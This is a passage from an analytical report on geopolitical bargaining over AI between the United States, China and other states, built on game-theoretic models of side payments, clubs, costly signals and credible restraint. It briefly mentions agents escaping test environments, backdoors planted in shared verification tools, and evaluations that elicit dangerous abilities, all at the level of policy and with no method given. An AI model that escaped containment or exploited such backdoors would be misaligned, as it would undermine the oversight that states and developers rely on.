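The deal becomes acceptable once *s* is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. At that point the state gains 6.43 and its partner gains 8.57, which is still a third more. A small payment is enough because each unit adds 1 to the state's own gain and also narrows the gap by 2, which is worth another 6 at k = 3.

For any deal that favours the partner, the smallest payment that secures agreement is (k(W − V) − V)/(1 + 2k), provided this is positive. The payment rises with k but never exceeds half the original gap. At k = 10, the state in the example would need about 1.14. A state that cared only about the gap would accept 1.5, which would leave each side with 7.5. In theory, then, a partner with 9 can always afford the payment.

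Governments have offered little so far. In July 2026, Baerbock described plans for a UN fund for AI but said it was too early to discuss figures. The same week, the ITU and its partners launched a commission to widen access to AI. Its 40-plus members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but neither the American nor the Chinese government joined. The founders modelled it on a commission for broadband that began in 2010. Fifteen years later, as Stokel-Walker points out, a quarter of the world's people were still offline. That record gives poor countries reason to discount a voluntary promise of access, although even more people might have been offline without the broadband commission.

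What countries receive matters as much as how much they receive. Benefit-sharing distributes what AI produces without changing the balance of power, while power-sharing changes that balance. For example, a government shares benefits when it sends another country medicines discovered with AI, and shares power when it sends the model that discovered them, along with the chips and staff to build a better one.

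| What the leader shares | Can the leader take it back? | Likely effect on who is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Money or medicines | Not once the recipient has used them | Small, unless the sums are very large |
| Monitored use of a model on the leader's own servers | Yes, at any time | Small while the monitoring works |
| An older model that anyone can download | No | Depends on how far the leader has moved on |
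| Chips that can train new models | Only with great difficulty | Large |
| A vote on what the leader builds next | Only by breaking the agreement | Large |

The boundary between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurred because a large enough gift of money can buy chips. In CADE's account of the Geneva summary, requests quickly moved from benefits to power. Delegates wanted to go beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. Using a foreign model benefits a country, but being able to build its own also gives it some power.

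A leader may refuse to make the required transfer if it expects the rival to use it to gain more later. Suppose the leader hands over the 3/7 as technical know-how, and the rival then uses that know-how to take a further amount *x* from the leader in markets or influence. The leader ends up with 8.57 − *x* and the rival with 6.43 + *x*. If the leader also has k = 3, it will refuse once it expects *x* to exceed 15/7, or about 2.1. At that threshold, the leader has lost 2.57 in total, including the original 0.43, which leaves it with 6.43 and the rival with 8.57. The leader's utility is then zero, although it is still much better off than without a deal.

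Sharing therefore works best with small countries that could not become competitors, which is where a leader needs it least. To persuade China to stop developing its most advanced systems, the United States would probably have to offer much more, because Chinese officials would be giving up their own route to power in exchange for benefits that Washington could cancel. The leader's ability to monitor access and switch it off makes sharing safe for the leader but unattractive to a rival. An irrevocable transfer would appeal more to China, but American officials would see it as unsafe.

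Some transfers to a rival avoid this problem because they reduce a shared danger and have few other effects. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The designs helped the Soviet Union control its own arsenal, which also protected the United States from a Soviet accident. A comparable transfer in AI might be a method for stopping an agent from escaping its test environment, provided the method did not also make the agent more capable.

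### Rival clubs and open models

Unlike side payments, clubs do not require the two main competitors to make a deal with each other. China began to build one at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2024 conference produced a declaration on AI development and safety, and the 2025 conference added a 13-point action plan and a call for a new international organisation. In July 2026, China unveiled the World AI Cooperation Organization (Jamestown Foundation, *Xi bids for global leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026).

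Xi had presented the idea to APEC in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, citing Xinhua, reports that he said the body could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Trump had flown home before that session. The organisation has 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but no major Western democracy has joined. Asia Society describes it as an infrastructure and capacity project for developing countries that runs alongside the UN process, not within it. Its offer closely resembles what governments had prioritised in their submissions to the Dialogue.

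The United States has its own clubs. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on AI supply chains. They agreed to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The Next Web (2026) reports that the G7 group of rich democracies has developed a "trusted partner" framework without consulting developing countries, and contrasts the framework with China's offers of technology and talent.

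A small change to the earlier example shows why clubs are attractive. Suppose that the United States has a k of 3 towards China but only 0.5 towards India. It refuses a deal worth 6 to itself and 9 to China, but the same deal with India gives it a utility of 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. China gains nothing from that deal while the United States gains 6, so if China also has a k of 3, its utility is −18, even though it has lost nothing. A club therefore eases its members' worry that their main rival will share the gains, but it increases the rival's worry about falling behind, and the rival may predictably respond by founding another club.

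If China's club then brings it a gain of 6 as well, the two sides are level again. Both may be richer, but neither club gives one side any say over what the other builds. The harm from an accident would also not be limited to one club's members. Clubs also compete for countries in between. India signed the San Francisco Declaration shortly after hosting a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, where Xi proposed a shared cloud platform and an open-source AI community. A government in India's position can seek better terms from both sides as long as neither makes it choose.

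Open models do not fit neatly into either kind of club, because a Chinese company that publishes a model's parameters gives them to American competitors as well as to users in Kenya or Brazil. Xi has made such models central to his appeal to developing countries, warning in July that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". China gives up fairly little by sharing them. It is about half a year behind the United States, so American developers already have something better and learn little from Chinese models. A poorer country, however, gets a model that it can run and adapt without paying a foreign supplier or fearing that the supplier will cut it off. China gains influence and users without needing American agreement.

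The same reasoning suggests that this openness might not last, because rivals could learn more from each release as Chinese models get closer to the frontier. Asia Society notes that press reports in 2026 said Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, although leaders of Chinese AI companies said they had felt no government pressure to close them. Relative-gains theory predicts such restrictions from a country that has nearly caught up, but they could equally reflect fear of misuse.

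### When a narrow topic is still about power

Forums can also limit themselves to subjects where one state's gain does not threaten another. For example, China is no weaker if Japan gets better at catching fraudsters. APEC's leaders said almost nothing about governing advanced AI, but they encouraged their economies to address data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of new technologies, according to *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, from the Russian state news agency TASS. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a pledge on child safety.

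A narrow agenda does not help if the topic is military power. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have a narrower agenda than the general AI summits but have had less success with the strongest states.

| REAIM summit | Who endorsed its closing document | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended |
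| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |

None of these documents was binding, so the fall in support is hard to blame on the burden of complying. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead. But relations between the United States and Europe were also strained at the time of the summit, and the United States had a different president from the one who had endorsed the earlier texts, so relative gains are only part of the explanation.

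UN votes on military AI attract larger majorities but meet the same resistance. In December 2024, 159 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea opposed it. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a resolution in committee that urged further work towards rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Five voted against it, including Russia and, this time, the United States. Such General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Most of the countries in these majorities are not building autonomous weapons, so their votes can show what most governments want without reassuring a state about the few countries that are building them.

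The Global Dialogue avoided this problem by covering civilian but not military AI. Guterres told delegates that AI "does not respect that line", since armed forces already use the same models and chips. The exclusion made it easier for governments to talk, but military uses give states the most reason to fear one another's gains.

### Safety research that gives little away

Research on AI safety seems an ideal narrow topic because everyone wants systems that do as their operators intend, but some of it also makes systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which both reduces harmful behaviour and makes the model more useful. A leader that shares such a method may unintentionally make its rival more capable.

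Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways joint safety work could harm a participant. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, which a state would dislike if it wanted to be the only one to benefit. It could help a rival more than it helps the leader. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers are trying to defend. And it could let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in something both sides use. Only the second concerns relative gains directly, but the others can also shift the balance of power.

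They then assess four areas of research for these risks, and judge cooperation on verification and protocols to be less challenging than on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area of research | Example | How it could still help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips or data-centre security |
| Protocols | A common format for reporting AI incidents | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
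| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The rival uses the cluster to build more capable systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's skill at hacking | The rival learns how to bring out, or aim for, dangerous abilities |

Protocols leak little knowledge because they mostly record what all sides already know, so in Grieco's terms the gains are nearly equal. If joint work on a common procedure is worth 2 to each side, each side's utility is 2 whatever the value of k. By contrast, a leader with k = 3 that brings most of the expertise to a joint research project, and so gains 2 while its rival gains 4, values the project at −4. Reviews of published research, like the UN panel's report, are similar to protocols because they cover material already available to all sides, although governments may pressure the authors.

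Verification research develops ways to check a claim that someone has already made, so it need not uncover anything new about how a system works. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used will not make the resulting model more intelligent. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The danger is that a verification tool could have a secret backdoor that would let its maker cheat and still pass. Developing the tool in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder, though not impossible.

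Evaluations carry more risk than they seem to, because testers must first get a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do. The techniques for doing so often improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives a rival a target for developing that skill. Joint work on whether tests are reliable, or on models' tendency to produce false or biased content, reveals much less that a rival could use.

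Infrastructure varies even more. The British and Singaporean governments have each backed AI testing software that others can use without learning state secrets, but people can use a large computing cluster to train dangerous systems as easily as to study safe ones. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a rival would struggle to gain a big, undetected advantage from a shared cluster, because the other participants could watch what it was doing. This holds only for work done on the cluster, and researchers can take home what they learn there.

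All these rankings are a group of experts' judgements, not measurements of how much capability has leaked in past projects. The paper does not claim to have found the most suitable areas, and it advises governments not to rule out the harder two. Researchers also cooperate without waiting for their governments. American and Chinese researchers write AI papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries, although most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author.

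Protocols can help a country gain on its rival even if no technical secrets leak, because a test influences which models foreign governments will buy. A Chinese state research academy is leading an international project, begun in Geneva in July 2026, to turn an ITU standard for testing AI models into a worldwide system. Stokel-Walker quotes the chair of an ITU study group, who works for an American chip company, as saying that his friends in China had planned and organised themselves for this while Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was. Bucknall and colleagues think that Chinese misuse of standards bodies is more the exception than the rule, but a country can gain this advantage even from an honestly written test.

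## What makes a signal of benign intent believable?

Governments readily sign AI declarations when doing so requires no sacrifice, so their signatures reveal little about their intentions. A state's behaviour gives a rival evidence of benign intent only if a hostile state would be less likely to behave the same way.

### How a rival should update its belief

In the game of holding back or racing, a state should hold back only if it puts the chance that the other will do so at two thirds or more. Suppose a rival starts with a belief of 0.4 that the leader is benign, and expects a benign leader to hold back and a hostile one to race. The rival will race unless something changes its mind. Now the leader does something that a share *b* of benign states and a share *h* of hostile states would also do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives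 the rival's new belief:

New belief = 0.4*b* / (0.4*b* + 0.6*h*)

If the leader announces that it wants only peace, both *b* and *h* are 1, because every state, benign or hostile, would say the same. The belief stays at 0.4. Theorists call such a statement cheap talk.

If the leader instead takes a step that 90% of benign states but only 30% of hostile ones would take, the rival's belief that the leader is benign rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or two thirds. At that point holding back and racing are equally good for the rival, and any further evidence of good intent makes holding back better.

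How persuasive a step is depends only on the ratio of *b*, the share of benign states that would take it, to *h*, the share of hostile states that would. A rare step that 9% of benign and 3% of hostile states would take is therefore as persuasive as any other step with a ratio of 3. To raise a rival's belief that a state is benign to two-thirds, the ratio has to be at least 3 if that belief starts at 0.4, 8 if it starts at 0.2, and 18 if it starts at 0.1. Gestures that would convince a wary rival may do almost nothing to persuade a deeply suspicious one.

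If the rival expects 90% of benign leaders to take the step, failing to take it lowers the rival's belief that a leader is benign from 0.4 to about 0.09, even if the leader's only reason was opposition from its own legislature. Smaller steps can add up. Two steps that are each twice as likely to come from a benign state as from a hostile one would together raise the belief from 0.4 to 0.73. But this assumes that the steps are independent evidence, and a hostile state that fakes the first has a strong reason to fake the second.

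Talk is rarely worthless in practice. Patell and Guest argue that years of diplomacy in which officials repeat the same goals give rivals some evidence, though it is noisy. If 80% of benign states and 70% of hostile ones would keep up such a message, hearing it raises a rival's belief that the state is benign from 0.4 to 0.43. Actions can easily cancel out that gain. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War, in which Mao Zedong dismissed American promises of restraint after American troops crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950.

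### Costly enough, but not too costly

A state can spend heavily to signal benign intent and still not be convincing. In the running game, two distrustful states both race and get 2 each. If a benign state could persuade its rival to hold back, it would get 4, a gain of 2. A hostile state would exploit the rival's trust by racing alone and get 5, a gain of 3. If both types could buy the rival's trust by burning money, the benign state would burn up to 2 and the hostile state up to 3, so any amount large enough to deter the hostile state would also deter the benign one.

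A useful signal has to hurt hostile states more than benign ones. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy states can use such signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. In the basic model, states play two rounds. Cooperating in the first round is risky because the other side may take advantage, but it shows that a state is willing to take that risk. Kydd developed the theory further in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

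The running game can illustrate this, though the numbers are not Kydd's. Before the main game, the two states play a trial round with the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, the size of the trial. Each state thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is benign. Each expects a benign state to hold back in the trial and a hostile one to race, and will trust the other in the main game only if both held back in the trial.

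In a trial with *s* = 0.9, a benign state that holds back gets 3.6 in the trial and 4 afterwards if the other state is benign, or 0 and then 2 if the other state is hostile. Its total averages 4.24. If it races in the trial, it does better against a hostile state but loses the trust of a benign one, and its total averages 4.16, so holding back is slightly better. A hostile state has different payoffs and prefers to race.

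| Size of the trial (*s*) | Benign state: holds back / races | Hostile state: holds back / races | Who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.12 / 2.48 | 3.52 / 2.64 | Both types |
| 0.9 | 4.24 / 4.16 | 4.64 / 4.88 | Only benign states |
| 1.2 | 4.72 / 4.88 | 5.12 / 5.84 | Neither |

The small trial fails because a hostile state would behave well to earn trust it could exploit later, so good behavior doesn't reassure its rival. The large trial fails because it exposes a benign state to too much harm if the other state is hostile. With these payoffs, only trials between three quarters of the size of the main game and its full size distinguish benign states from hostile ones. A state that would race in a single game, where its belief stays at 0.4, can learn enough from such a trial to cooperate.

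The range of useful trials depends on the initial level of trust. If each state puts the chance that the other is benign below two sevenths (about 29%), no trial of any size works in this example. Theorists disagree about how common such cases are. Offensive realists, who think anarchy forces states to assume the worst about each other, expect even benign states to end up competing. Others think benign states should always be able to find a signal large enough to be credible but small enough to risk. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports a laboratory test of Kydd's model that strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted. This is some evidence that people reason roughly as the model assumes, though a player in a laboratory risks far less than a government that gives up weapons.

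### Gorbachev's troop cuts

The end of the Cold War is the main historical case for Kydd's theory. On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would, without asking for anything in return, cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, about a tenth of the total. By 1991 it would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. In all, 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks would leave those three countries. Including the European part of the Soviet Union, the cuts would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

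The size of Gorbachev's promised cuts fits the theory fairly well. NATO had estimated the month before that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had about 51,500 tanks in Europe to its own 16,400. After losing 10,000, the Pact would still have had roughly two and a half times as many as NATO, so a Soviet Union that only wanted to defend itself could have made the cut safely. A Soviet Union planning to attack would have given up more, because a surprise attack depended most on the forward tank divisions and river-crossing troops that Gorbachev promised to withdraw.

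Sceptics had two good replies. The Pact would still have a large advantage after the cuts, so even a hostile leader might have thought them worth making. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, and a hostile leader might have wanted to save money until it recovered. Suppose a Western official thought that 90% of benign Soviet leaderships would make the cuts, but that 60% of hostile ones would too. If the official initially put the probability that the leadership was benign at 0.4, the cuts would raise it only to 0.5, which is too low to justify holding back in the running game.

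Western governments responded unevenly. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had already said in November 1988 that the Cold War was over. NATO's foreign ministers welcomed the Soviet cuts but pointed to the advantage that would remain. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and ordered a long review of policy towards Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. At the end of May, Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside Soviet territory. A treaty in November 1990 limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks.

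By then there was much more evidence of Soviet intentions. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Moscow had let communist governments across eastern Europe fall without sending in its army. Letting its allies go was far harder to explain as a trick than the troop cuts had been, because a hostile Soviet Union would have wanted to keep them. The speech seems to have opened the way for Western concessions without being enough to secure them.

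Historians differ on how much trust contributed to the end of the Cold War. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, reports that Western and Russian scholars broadly agree that Gorbachev's policies were the proximate cause, but he thinks that focusing almost exclusively on them frames the puzzle too narrowly. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust. However, a government can sign a treaty with a rival it doesn't trust, especially when the rival is visibly getting weaker. The case is therefore better evidence that costly steps can start cooperation than that they convinced Western leaders of Soviet good intent.

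### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands, by creating a penalty they will suffer if they break their word, or sink costs, by incurring a cost immediately that they cannot recover. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two differences gives four possibilities, and Quek named the other two instalment costs and reducible costs.

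| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | A president publicly pledges to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk | At once | No | A government pays for AI safety research and gives the results away |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | A government binds itself to fund an international AI testing centre for 20 years |
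| Reducible | At once | Yes, a sender that keeps its word gets some or all of it back | A government places money in escrow and recovers it only if it honours its pledge |

Patell and Guest suggest the sovereignty pledge and the escrow. An earlier report, *Decoding Intentions* (2023) by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI policy.

In the running game, a hostile state whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. A sunk cost of 2 lowers these payoffs to 3 and 2, so the state still races. A penalty of 2 for breaking a promise to hold back lowers only the payoff from racing, to 3, so the state keeps its promise. Losing a deposit of 2 would have the same effect. Tied hands and reducible costs can therefore change what a hostile state does, because they depend on its later behaviour, whereas sunk and instalment costs can only help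 others guess its type. A decisive lead would weaken all of these signals, because the gain from breaking a promise would be much larger.

Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host. Construction is a sunk cost, and upkeep is an instalment cost, which he puts at about $260 million a year for a typical NATO base. He also counts the continuing risk of an accident. Instalment costs are less certain than sunk costs because a government may stop paying them. A 20-year promise to fund a testing centre will do little to reassure a rival that expects the next legislature to cancel it, unless something such as a penalty for withdrawing ties the government's hands.

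Most of this theory concerns threats, and signals that strengthen a threat can weaken an assurance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Quek treats this as a reducible cost, because the move would prove worthwhile if war came. The evacuation left the United States with less to lose in a war, which made its threat to fight more believable. A state that wants to reassure a rival instead needs a cost that it recovers by staying at peace. If a government spends heavily on protecting its own power grid from AI-enabled attacks, a nervous rival may conclude that the government expects to start a fight.

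### Do people believe assurances?

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read about Country X, which threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Sending the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and respondents rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
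|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost was no more convincing than no cost, except when X could recover it by keeping its word. A high cost was clearly more convincing than none for three of the four kinds of cost. For the fourth, instalment costs, the difference could have been due to chance. A low-cost signal may therefore be a waste of effort, perhaps because observers infer that the sender was unwilling to bear a higher cost.

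The table is less useful for ranking the four kinds. Even at a cost of 0, the threats' average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone shifted answers by more than most of the costs did. Also, the experiment tested threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

A threat depends on an implied promise. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping will keep it safe. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma and uses the nuclear negotiations with Iran as his case. An AI leader that threatens to cut off a rival's chips unless it stops training a model faces the same difficulty, because the rival may expect to lose the chips even if it stops.

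Cebul and colleagues tested assurances in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents played a policy adviser in an imagined crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened to pressure American forces if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

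| What varied | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| China was militarily superior | −0.18 | +0.40 |
| China had kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No clear effect |

A good record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. These results matter for the leader in AI because they suggest that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises less believable. A record of restraint can make up for this, and in this study it more than did so. But the effect of 0.34 is only a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, and China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in answers. Regional military superiority is also a much smaller advantage than the lead some governments fear AI could bring.

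In this experiment, China's bad record included both aggression towards Vietnam and a broken agreement, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression alone. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace. All respondents then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. Reading about the broken commitment lowered the average rating by 0.40 for China and by 0.16 for Japan (from 3.07 to 2.91). The share who would believe future commitments fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 points for Japan, but the fall for Japan was not statistically significant.

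A rival such as China thus has more to lose than an ally does by breaking a promise of peace, which should help to deter it from doing so. But the damage may be limited. Takei also asked about support for the change in policy, willingness to work with the country's government, and trust in its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results (four for each country) showed a significant drop, and willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either country. A leader might reasonably expect to break an AI pledge and still be able to work with other countries.

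Tying hands also depends on the rival knowing that a leader would suffer for breaking his word. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) found, in an experiment with 1,404 Americans, that people in the threatened country recognise that the other side's leader would suffer at home for backing down. The evidence on promises of peace is weaker. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans disapproved of a president who had promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but Takei and Paolino (2023) did not find the same effect when they repeated the experiment.

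### Seeing what one expects to see

All of this assumes that observers ask how likely a hostile state would be to send the same signal. Political psychologists have long objected that observers instead interpret the signal to fit their existing suspicions. They attribute a rival's concessions to weakness or outside pressure, but its threatening actions to its character. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that good behaviour therefore does little to improve a state's reputation. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, studies cases in which rivals failed to reach an agreement even though both would have preferred at least one available deal to none.

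Such a bias would do more damage than a low starting belief. A rival that starts at 0.2 but judges evidence fairly can still be persuaded by a few convincing steps. If it instead dismisses every step as something a hostile state would also have done, it treats *b* and *h* as equal, and its belief never changes. The reassuring state may then give up, which the rival will take as proof that it was right.

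Cebul and colleagues accept that observers interpret the same behaviour differently but argue that observers still learn from it. In their experiment, Americans who read that China, a country many of them already distrusted, had kept a single agreement became more willing to believe its next promise. Mercer's argument implies that they should have attributed China's good behaviour to circumstances. But the respondents read one undisputed account of what China had done, whereas officials usually hear several conflicting accounts, often from colleagues whose careers depend on the rival being dangerous.

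A state facing a suspicious rival can also choose steps that are harder to explain away. Scowcroft could see the troop cuts of 1988 as a manoeuvre to split NATO, but that reading became much less plausible once Moscow had let its own alliance collapse. But such steps leave the state exposed, so it needs some trust in its rival before it will take them. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine examine this willingness to accept vulnerability in the treaty that Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987 to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. The two leaders had already met at two summits, and the second, at Reykjavik in 1986, had ended without a deal.

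## Can a leader bind itself not to exploit a decisive lead?

Reagan and Gorbachev could take risks for each other partly because neither could have won a nuclear war, before or after their treaty. If AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, that state would have to keep its promises when nobody could punish it for breaking them.

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive lead. They call this policy restraint, meaning that the United States would not threaten the survival of other states even if AI let it do so easily. The aim is to dissuade a rival from preventive action, such as a strike or sabotage to stop the United States from becoming stronger later. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit too, since a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if it won, though some Americans may see restraint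 as a concession to adversaries. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States deliberately designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

### Why a decisive lead makes promises harder to believe

A loss that seems large to a state today may seem trivial once that state is dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose the United States deposits 2% of a year's national output with a neutral country as security for its promise not to exploit a lead. If AI then multiplies American output by ten, the deposit is worth only 0.2% of a year's output, while the gains from breaking the promise have probably grown. Past good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence, because the way a government treats countries that can retaliate does not show how it would treat them if they could not.

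Models of signalling usually assume that a state's type, meaning its intentions, stays the same. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because elections bring in new leaders and leaders change their minds. A rival might trust the current president and still fear the next one. It may also suspect that power itself will change American aims, and there is no record to judge by because no official has ever held power on this scale.

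### The signalling game

Patell and Guest model the problem as a three-step game. The leader, which may be benign or hostile ("restrained" or "aggressive" in their terms), first decides whether to send a signal of restraint. The rival sees the signal but not the leader's type, and either takes preventive action or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

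| What happens | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival takes preventive action | −c | −c |
| The rival waits and the leader exploits its lead | V_D − m if hostile, −m if benign | −V_B |
| The rival waits and the leader holds back | 0 | 0 |

Each side loses c in a preventive conflict. A hostile leader would gain V_D from dominance, and the rival would lose V_B from being exploited, which is more than it would lose from fighting (V_B > c). The table shows the version in which the leader ties its hands with a pledge and suffers a penalty m for breaking it.

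If the penalty m is at least V_D, a hostile leader gains nothing by exploiting its lead, so it makes the pledge and keeps it, just as a benign leader does. The pledge therefore doesn't reveal the leader's type, but the rival no longer needs to know it. Suppose c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100. A penalty of 50 keeps the peace if the rival believes it is that large. With a penalty of 30, a hostile leader would make the pledge, wait until it was dominant and then break it for a net gain of 20. A deposit that the leader gets back by keeping its word must also be at least V_D.

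Sunk costs of any size cannot distinguish a benign leader from a hostile one, because the hostile leader again gains more from the rival's trust. A benign leader would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid war, while a hostile one would accept up to 60 because it would also gain 50 from dominance. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Tied hands cannot reveal the leader's type in this basic game either, because a hostile leader can always make the pledge and keep it, which gives it 0 rather than the −10 it would get from war. Patell and Guest therefore add a quantity, r, for what a hostile leader thinks it would lose by leaving its lead unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. The two types can now behave differently, but only if V_D is at most m − c and c is at most r. If m is 65 and r is 15, for example, a hostile leader that makes the pledge gets −15 whether it keeps or breaks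 it, but gets −10 if it refuses and the rival attacks. It therefore refuses, while a benign leader makes the pledge and gets peace.

The rival learns which type of leader it faces, but if the leader is hostile, the outcome is the war that restraint was supposed to prevent. When r exceeds c, no penalty can get a hostile leader both to make the pledge and to keep it.

To model the type shift problem, Patell and Guest suppose that a benign leader turns hostile with probability p before it gains its advantage. The rival waits only if p is at most c/V_B, which is 10% with the numbers above. A rival that puts the chance of such a turn at 3% a year will wait if the advantage is three years away (a total chance of about 9%) but not if it is four years away (about 11%).

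Patell and Guest present this as a way the tied-hands result can fail, but a penalty of at least V_D would also stop a leader that turned hostile later, because it would still gain nothing by breaking the pledge. Their calculation applies when the penalty is too small, when a new government values dominance more than the rival had assumed, or when the rival is relying on its opinion of the leader's character. The power shift problem is the more basic of the two because it weakens the penalties that would otherwise protect a rival if the leader turned hostile.

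### How sure does a rival need to be?

In the game, the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments would be much less sure, which makes reassurance easier.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the rival would lose 10 (c) from preventive conflict and 100 (V_B) from exploitation. If the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, it waits only if it is at least 90% confident that the leader's intent is benign. If it thinks the advantage is only 20% likely, 50% confidence is enough, because the expected loss from waiting is 20% × 50% × 100, or 10. In general, the rival needs a confidence of at least 1 − c/(d × V_B), where d is the probability it assigns to the leader gaining the advantage.

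| Chance of a decisive advantage | Confidence needed if conflict costs the rival 10 | If it costs 30 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | None |
| 20% | 50% | None | None |

These differences greatly affect how strong a leader's signals must be. A rival that starts out 40% confident that the leader is benign needs evidence 13.5 times as likely to come from a benign leader as from a hostile one to reach 90% confidence. To reach 50%, a ratio of 1.5 is enough.

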